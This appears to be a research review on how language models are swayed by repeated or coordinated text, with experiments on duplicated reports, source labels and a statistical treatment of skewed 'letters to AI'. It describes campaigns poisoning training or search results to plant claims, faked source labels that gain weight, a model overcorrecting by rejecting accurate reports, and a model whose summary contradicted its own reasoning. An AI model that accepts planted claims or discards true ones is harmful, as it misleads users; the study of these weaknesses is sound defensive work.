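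In all of these experiments, a source became "reliable" by agreeing with the rest of the training text. A campaign that supplies most of the text on a subject may therefore lead a model to trust the campaign's websites more, as well as to accept its claims on that subject. Suppose ten independent pages discuss a scandal at a small hospital, and a campaign adds 90 reworded pages that name no source and agree with its news site. That is the nine-to-one ratio that reversed the preference for newspapers. If the result carries over to pretraining, the model would also lean toward the site's next claim, even if nobody else has written about it.

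The same process can hurt a careless campaign. On heavily reported subjects, most other text contradicts the Pravda network. Each contradiction should make a model learn less from the network's sites, if the model can identify which pages come from them.

These experiments used older models and small, artificial datasets, and nobody seems to have repeated them on a current commercial model. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes a later experiment on repetition in training. In 2025, Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on text with a growing share of false claims, and the models' answers flipped much more often as that share rose. But the experiment didn't compare copies with independent sources, so it can't show whether a model discounts copies as it learns.

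### Scattered mistakes and one shared mistake

Suppose that 50 web pages correctly give 1987 as the year the nurse's hospice opened, and another 50 get it wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the wrong pages might name 25 different years, with two pages for each. A model that copied these frequencies would give 1987 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 2%, so its most likely answer would be correct even if it couldn't tell which pages were right. If a campaign wrote all 50 wrong pages and gave 1991 each time, the model would give 1987 and 1991 a probability of 50% each.

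Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do any better than copying frequencies. The models learned from mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced every error in problems of the same type. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

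share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

Krestnikov's measure sums over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, so scattered mistakes don't make the correct answer look stronger than it is. A model that copied frequencies would score 50%. The usual method, which compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution, would have greatly exaggerated the preference for truth. It gave 87% for the 86-million-parameter model, while Krestnikov's measure gave 59%.

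| Model size (parameters) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The three larger models have a different design, and Krestnikov tested them on problems they hadn't seen. The smallest model scored low against random errors partly because it is a weak model that gave much of its probability to solutions that never appeared in training. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability, so the scores just below 50% against that rule (43.5% to 48.8% across the four smallest sizes) don't mean that models prefer falsehood. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, these scores rose to between 46.7%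 and 49.3%.

A model can learn to favour the truth a little over scattered mistakes. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still got about 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that its frequency would predict. When the mistakes all followed one rule, models had no such preference for the truth and favoured whichever kind of solution was more frequent. They preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

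A coordinated message resembles the single false rule, because its copies agree with each other no matter how much their wording differs. Selection bias can have the same effect without any coordination. If people write to future AI because they fear it, their errors go in the same direction and don't cancel out as unrelated memory errors would.

This result is tentative because the models are far smaller than commercial ones and had no post-training, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Krestnikov also swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and models again showed no preference for the true version. But when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, models did prefer the correct answer, giving it 55.6% of the probability, and nobody knows why. An earlier draft explained the preference for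 truth by arguing that correct text is easier to compress, but Krestnikov withdrew that explanation after two experiments designed to support it turned out to measure something else.

Mathematics is probably an easy case, since a model can in principle check a solution against the problem, but it can't check a claim about what most dying people want in the same way.

### When the source is in the prompt

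A chatbot that looks up web pages is better placed to recognise a source, because it has the page's text and usually its address. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models use this information. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to 4chan, a fan-fiction site and unsigned conspiracy tracts. They labelled each document with its supposed source and told the models to ignore untrustworthy ones.

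All the models could tell which sources were better, but they often failed to use that judgement when answering. When only a dubious source answered a question, GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated its answer at least 95% of the time instead of saying they didn't know. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the source. Models did much better when a reputable source contradicted the dubious one. In most such pairings, o3 and o4-mini gave the reputable source's answer more than 90% of the time. Similarly, the audits of Russian propaganda found that models did better on the massacre in Bucha, which many journalists covered, than on the village of Volnoye, which hardly any did.

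In a third task, models wrote summaries from one good source and one bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction. Models that reason before answering generally did better, perhaps because they can refer back to their judgement of a source. The scores also count excessive caution as failure. On pairs of real news articles with planted contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it rarely repeated the bad source.

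These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at recognising true claims but no better at taking a source's reliability into account. The models' ratings of news sources were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with outside ratings. But the amount by which a source changed a model's answer had a correlation of only 0.089 with the source's reliability. That figure rose to 0.46 when the researchers measured reliability by the models' own ratings, so part of the problem is that those ratings are wrong. The test may also somewhat understate the models' ability, because a user merely asserted that a source had made a claim, which a model could reasonably treat as hearsay.

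Repetition can override a model's preference for one source over another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and products. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although a campaign can fake or buy both circulation and followers.

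The researchers then showed the social media account's table twice and the government's table once. All 13 models switched to the social media version, although both copies came from the same account. When two different accounts shared a single table, the models stayed with the government's version. So the models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources supported it, which is nearly the opposite of what Goldman would advise.

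Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Their tests made models choose immediately between two answers, so a model that can reason first might resist repetition better.

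Another way to judge a chatbot is to check whether it reports that its sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) put 100 contentious questions to GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, along with web pages that contradicted each other. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking for balanced answers barely changed this. But the measure treats all pages as equally reliable, so a model that rightly dismissed a campaign's website would score as badly as one that missed the disagreement.

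Source labels help only if they are true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing confirms the claim. If a model gives extra weight to text labelled as a government report, anyone can get that weight by adding the label. Even accurate labels may not help much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews one system in which keeping source labels raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points overall. Accuracy rose on one set of questions and fell on another.

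### When someone points out the copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat reprints as separate confirmations. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed each one to four models in news reports from invented outlets. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the percentage they accepted in other conditions.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
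|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports and a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports and a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and the note made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled identical copies better, since the rise in its acceptance rate from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, which is how a campaign with a rewriting tool would present its claims.

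The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrect. The model accepted about 64% of the claims when it saw only one copy of the report, and it would have accepted about as many from three copies if it had counted them as one report, but it accepted none. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so this kind of suspicion leads a model to reject accurate reports along with false ones.

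More recent models can follow a rule about copies precisely, though it may be the wrong rule for the case. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models a puzzle with an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in one source's reports and told the models how strong it was.

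Three agreeing reports from one source count as three separate reports if their errors are independent. They count as only 1.7 reports if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as 1.27 at 0.6, and as one at 1, when the reports are copies. Even a moderate correlation therefore removes most of the value of the extra reports.

In all 744 cases where the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once. Following it made their answers less accurate because it meant discarding good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in those cases, but did better with it when the reports were pure copies. The best instruction therefore depends on how closely the reports are connected, which models are told in the puzzle but not on the web.

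### Working it out from the text alone

Without a note, a reader has to infer copying from the text. Metales and colleagues found that a program that compares wording linked none of 200 AI-rewritten news articles to their originals. They then compared names. A rewriting tool tends to keep the people, places and organisations in a story, while a reporter who covers the same event independently usually mentions some others. Given one rewrite and one independent report, this test identified the rewrite 98% to 99% of the time.

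It did much worse outside the laboratory, recognising only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one. A campaign can also adapt by adding invented details. In a test with 15,084 real articles and planted lies, phi4 accepted about 60% of the lies when it saw every report. Showing it only one report from each group of detected copies reduced this to 14% for ordinary rewrites, but only to 34% for rewrites with invented details. Separate outlets that agree to tell the same lie without copying each other remain an unsolved problem.

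The method would have little to use in letters to AI, because a post about what dying people want may not name anyone. It also needs both texts side by side. A developer or a search tool can put them together, but a finished model can't do that with documents it read in training.

Identifying an author by style is easier when the author is famous. Gwern reports that models recognise his anonymous comments, but the models have many years of his essays to compare those comments with. A stranger who posts from 500 new accounts has no known style, and can use an AI system to give each account a different one.

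Motive is even harder to recognise, and none of these experiments tests whether a model can do it. A paid campaigner could write a letter that reads exactly like the nurse's. To test this, researchers could give a model several hundred unsigned letters, some from separate people and some from one campaign, and ask how many people wrote them and which of those people would have written the same thing whether or not it was true. The set should include letters by people who used an AI system to tidy their English. A model that mistook these for campaign letters would discount many people who write in a second language, and the corpus already contains too little of their writing.

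## Whether a skewed sample can be corrected to speak for humanity

Even if a model detected every copy and every disguised source, the letters would still come from unusual people. Estimating what everyone else thinks would require knowing how much more likely some people are to write than others.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, a fifth believe that AI systems should have legal rights. One believer in 1,000 writes to future AI models about it. The other 8 million have little reason to write, and only one in 100,000 does. So 2,000 believers and 80 other people write, which makes believers 96% of the writers. If each believer posts ten times and everyone else posts once, believers supply 99.6% of the posts.

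### Weighting writers by how likely they were to write

A model that knew both writing rates could undo the selection. Each believer who wrote stands for 1,000 believers, and each of the other writers stands for 100,000 people:

(2,000 × 1,000) / (2,000 × 1,000 + 80 × 100,000) = 0.20

This method weights each writer by the inverse of their writing rate. It needs only the ratio between the rates. There are 25 believers for every other writer, so if the model thinks believers are k times as likely to write, its estimate is

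25 / (25 + k)

| Assumed ratio of writing rates (k) | Estimated share of believers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 (the true ratio) | 20% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

A model that used a ratio of 50 instead of 100 would estimate that a third of the country believes in AI rights. Being off by a factor of two would be a modest error, since nobody has measured the ratio for real letters to AI.

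The model can't infer the ratio from the letters either. The same 2,080 people might have written from a country where 96% of adults believe in AI rights and everyone is equally likely to write. To tell the two countries apart, the model needs information from outside the letters.

It also has to merge copies before applying the weights. If the believers reworded their posts well enough to pass as ten people each, the same weights would give 71%.

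Even with the right ratio and no copies, the estimate depends heavily on the 80 people who don't believe in AI rights. By chance alone, their number could easily be 62 or 98, which would move the estimate to 24% or 17%. The estimate is also easy to manipulate, because the weights make letters from the rarer group count for more and anyone can fake such a letter. An opponent of AI rights who sent 80 fake letters would cut the estimate to 11%, while a supporter would need to send more than 3,300 to double it.

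### Why 2,080 writers can be worth less than one person

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in an unweighted sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that writes, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how divided people are, and ρ is the correlation between writing and holding the opinion. This correlation is zero on average when researchers choose people at random, and positive when people who hold the opinion are more likely to write than those who don't.

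In the example f is 0.000208 and σ is 0.4, so the formula gives

0.0275 × 69.3 × 0.4 = 0.76

which is the gap between 96% and 20%. A correlation of 0.0275 would look negligible in most research. But it is nearly as high as it could be here, because hardly anyone writes, whatever they believe. If believers were the only people who wrote, ρ would still be just 0.029.

If the model had no letters and instead asked one adult chosen at random, it would have to estimate 0% or 100% from the answer, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 40 percentage points. The estimate from the letters is off by 76 points. By Meng's measure, which compares squared errors, the 2,080 writers are equivalent to a random sample of about 0.28 people. A reader who ignored the letters and guessed 50% would be off by only 30 points.

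The letters would also make a careless reader very confident, because the usual margin of error for 2,080 people puts the share of believers between 95% and 97%. More letters would make this false confidence worse, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). A country of a billion with the same writing rates would have 208,000 writers, and the margin would be a tenth as wide around the same wrong answer.

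His main real-world example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, he found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no better than answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample, but it assumes that the recorded answers are true. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises its use on surveys for this reason, since sampling is only one source of survey error. It was a reply to a study of American Covid vaccination surveys, which had found that two very large surveys reported smaller margins of error than a small traditional poll but were more biased. The objection is serious for letters to AI, because a campaigner may not believe what he posts, and weighting can't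 correct a false answer.

*Big data, big problems* also argues that the correlation doesn't help judge whether a survey can track trends. A sample with a constant skew can still show change. If the share of believers rose from 20% to 25%, about 2,500 of them would write instead of 2,000. But writing rates can change too. The surge of Spiralist manifestos in April 2025 probably came more from one chatbot than from a change in public opinion about AI.

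### Reweighting groups of people

Pollsters correct skewed samples with post-stratification. They group respondents by age, region or level of education, work out the result within each group, and then average the groups in proportion to their known shares of the country's population. They use these traits because they seldom know how a person's opinion affects their willingness to answer.

Suppose half the adults in the example live in cities, where 30% believe in AI rights, and half in the countryside, where 10% do. Suppose also that one in 1,000 city adults and one in 100,000 rural adults write, whether or not they believe in AI rights. The cities then produce 5,000 writers and the countryside 50. About 30% of the writers are believers, because nearly all of them live in cities. Giving each half of the country equal weight corrects the estimate to 20%.

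The original writing rates depend on belief, not on place. With those rates, believers are 98% of the writers in the cities and 92% in the countryside, so the same correction gives 95%.

| Who is likelier to write | Believers among writers | After reweighting city and countryside |
|---|---|---|
| City dwellers, whatever they believe | 30% | 20% |
| Believers, wherever they live | 96% | 95% |

Post-stratification fails in the second case because the writers differ from members of their own group who don't write. Adding age and education would help only if, among people who match on all of these traits, supporters and opponents of AI rights were about equally likely to write. Someone who writes an open letter to a superintelligence probably differs from their neighbours in ways that censuses don't record.

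Even careful polls have this problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a 2024 US election poll whose organisers matched the sample to the population. Among respondents whose votes the researchers could confirm, the correlation was still −0.0030 for Trump, compared with −0.0045 in 2016, and 0.0013 for Kamala Harris.

The method also fails when a group has no writers, because there are no letters to weight. A developer could use the views of a similar group instead, but that assumes the two groups agree. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests versions of a language model that imitate ten demographic groups, and none of the ten consists of people under 30.

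The alternative is to report a range. The ITU estimates that about 24% of people are offline. If 20% of people online held a view and nothing were known about people offline, the share of humanity holding it could be anywhere from 15%, if nobody offline held it, to 39%, if everyone offline did.

A sample of letters to AI is also hard to correct in practice because most web pages don't include the writer's age or schooling, which pollsters ask for. A model could guess both from the writing, but using an AI system to tidy the English removes many of the clues.

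### Surveys of what people think about AI

Surveys supply the outside information that letters lack, if the researchers choose whom to ask. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys and leaves out opt-in polls, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of American respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did when Pew repeated the question with a randomly recruited panel.

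In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the numbers varied greatly with the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. A model that uses a survey as a benchmark therefore has to match the question as well as the population.

In the letters to AI discussed earlier, people mostly ask for mercy, treat AI as a fellow mind, or hope that it will remember them. The American public has other priorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in a late September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about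 eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Control is a major concern of the fearful letter writers, but jobs are not a main theme of any of those letters.

The result on speed looks solid, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February. The two polls differ more on the less common answers. Only 2% told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly, perhaps partly because Pew recorded "not sure" as an answer and 16% gave it.

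Fear of extinction is much more common than the few letters about it might suggest. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The question encouraged worried answers, and probably few respondents have considered Turchin's forty arguments. But a model would be wrong about Americans if it treated this fear as peculiar to one internet forum.

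The American figures also can't be extended to humanity. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of adults in the US and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. In September 2026, two surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other, and their results seemed to conflict.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), written for the pollster Gallup, reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern. More adults had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the countries surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the US, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup ran the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products.

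Pew, however, found only one country, Israel, where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports medians of 37% who were more concerned than excited, 41% who felt both equally, and 46% who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The questions probably explain much of the difference. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot and worries about her job could truthfully give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a concerned one. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness at nearly equal levels worldwide, often in the same people. Letters to AI tend to come from people who fear it or love it, so a reader would miss the large number of people who feel both.

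None of these figures is an average over humanity. A count of countries gives Palestine as much weight as the US, and a median is only the result in the middle country.

Surveys can also show how other text is likely to be skewed. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that heavy internet users are more likely to be enthusiastic about AI, while women, older adults and people with less education express more concern. So ordinary web text may overstate people's enthusiasm for AI, even though many of the letters overstate their fear. The direction of the skew may depend on the subject, however, since TechSpot notes that people who know more about AI are also more worried about its effect on jobs.

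### Whose opinions models already reflect

Training brings a model's answers closer to some people's opinions than to others', so the model isn't neutral when it compares letters with surveys. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' answers with those of European Social Survey respondents. On average, the models matched Scandinavians and central Europeans best, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. The gap between Sweden, the best match, and Bulgaria, the worst, was larger than the gap within any single social or demographic factor the study examined.

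A match like this can be misleading because people who give moderate answers are easy to match, so the researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint of the scale. The ranking also doesn't show whether the gap comes from the training corpus or from post-training. Either way, a model may treat a letter from Sofia as less typical than one from Stockholm because it represents Swedish opinion more accurately.

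Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group won't necessarily fix this. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well models simulate opinion surveys, warns that broad categories can turn groups into caricatures, so it measures whether a model reproduces the full spread of opinion within a group. In the example, 30% of city dwellers believe in AI rights. A model that always gave city dwellers' most common answer, no, would never express the view of the 1.5 million who believe in AI rights.

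*Beyond Marginal Distributions* adds that a model should also reproduce how people's answers to different questions correlate. Suppose a fifth of the country believes in AI rights and a fifth wants to ban advanced AI. A model could get both figures right and still be wrong about whether these are the same people or two opposing camps, a difference that would matter greatly to anyone looking for a compromise.

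### A procedure for reading letters

Suppose someone asks a model that can search the 20,080 posts how many people in the invented country believe in AI rights. The model could reasonably start by considering who would write such a post. People who believe in AI rights have an obvious reason to address an AI, unlike people who have never thought about the subject. The model might judge that believers are 20 to 500 times as likely to write.

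It would then merge the copies, which leaves 2,080 writers. Applying the formula above to its range for the ratio gives a result between 5% and 56%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it rules out the 99.6% that a simple count of posts would give.

The next step is to look at text that nobody wrote for AI, such as product reviews, local news comments and arguments about other subjects in which people mention what they think of chatbots. These writers aren't representative either, but they differ from the public in other ways than people who write for AI do, and they had no reason to flatter or frighten an AI. If belief in AI rights is uncommon in this text, the upper half of the range becomes less plausible.

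Then the model should look for a survey. If a good one exists on the same question, the letters add almost nothing to the estimate. The AP-NORC poll has the same margin of error as a simple random sample of about 1,140 people. If a poll of that quality had asked about AI rights, and the model weighted its sources by their effective sample sizes, the 2,080 letters would get about 1/4,000 of the total weight. Meng similarly recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests.

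A survey on a related question can help in a less direct way. Once the model knows that 20% of the public and 96% of the writers believe in AI rights, it can calculate the ratio of writing rates:

(0.96 / 0.04) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 100

A survey error of three points either way would put the ratio between about 84 and 122. The model could then apply the ratio to an opinion that nobody has polled. If 90% of the writers thought it wrong to delete an old model, a ratio of 100 would imply that about 8% of the public agreed. Meng similarly suggests that pollsters can learn the correlation from one election and use it as a starting point for the next. The similar figures for Trump in 2016 and 2024 support this, but a ratio for one opinion may not fit another. With a ratio of 50, the estimate would rise from 8% to 15%.

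Last, the model should widen its range to allow for missing information, including the views of groups that wrote nothing. In this case, its answer might be that believers are probably a minority, perhaps between a tenth and a third, and that a survey would settle the question. A person could rely on this range more than on a single figure.

A trained model can't count or merge posts from memory. Developers could do this before training, or a search tool could do it while the model answers. Without either, the model can still take into account who would have written something and whether a survey exists, and give a less certain answer when that information is missing.

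### When the correction goes too far

A model can also discount letters too much. If it assumed that believers were 1,000 times as likely to write as nonbelievers, it would estimate that 2% of the country believes in AI rights, or about 240,000 people instead of 2 million. That is closer to the true share in percentage points than the uncorrected 96%, but it would lead the model to treat a fifth of the country as a fringe.

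Some evidence suggests that models overreact in this way. For example, the note about copies that Metales and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro made it reject claims it would often have accepted from a single report. Nobody seems to have tested whether a warning about unrepresentative authors has the same effect on how a model treats minority opinions.

Prevalence is also often the wrong thing to measure. A few hundred wheelchair users who write about a railway station know more about its ramps than most passengers do, because their needs are different. A representative survey of passengers would mostly record the views of people who have never needed a ramp. Meng points out that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. The letters from wheelchair users are a bad guide to how many passengers need ramps but a very good guide to whether the ramps work.

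Virologists are a tiny and untypical group, but a poll of the public can't replace what they know about a virus, because it shows only what people believe. Some people who write to AI have also studied their subject for years, and a reader can check their arguments without asking how many people agree. The skew in who writes is a reason to discount their claims about what humanity wants.

Critics are the hardest case because they usually have a grievance, which gives them an obvious reason to write. People harmed by a company are far more likely to complain than satisfied customers are to praise it, so a hundred complaints are weak evidence of how common the harm is. The complaints may still be accurate, and a hundred independent accounts of the same fault are a good reason to investigate. A model that dismissed these accounts as unreliable because they are unrepresentative would ignore the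 people best placed to report the fault.

AI developers have an interest in this mistake, since many of the people who write to AI criticise the industry. A developer could train a model to treat these critics as an unrepresentative minority and call this a correction for selection bias. The surveys would contradict the claim that the critics are unrepresentative, at least in the US, where most adults think AI is moving too fast.

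One safeguard is to reverse the letter's conclusion and check whether the model gives it the same weight. If a model gives little weight to an anxious letter because its author spends a lot of time on an AI forum, it should give just as little to a cheerful letter from the same forum.
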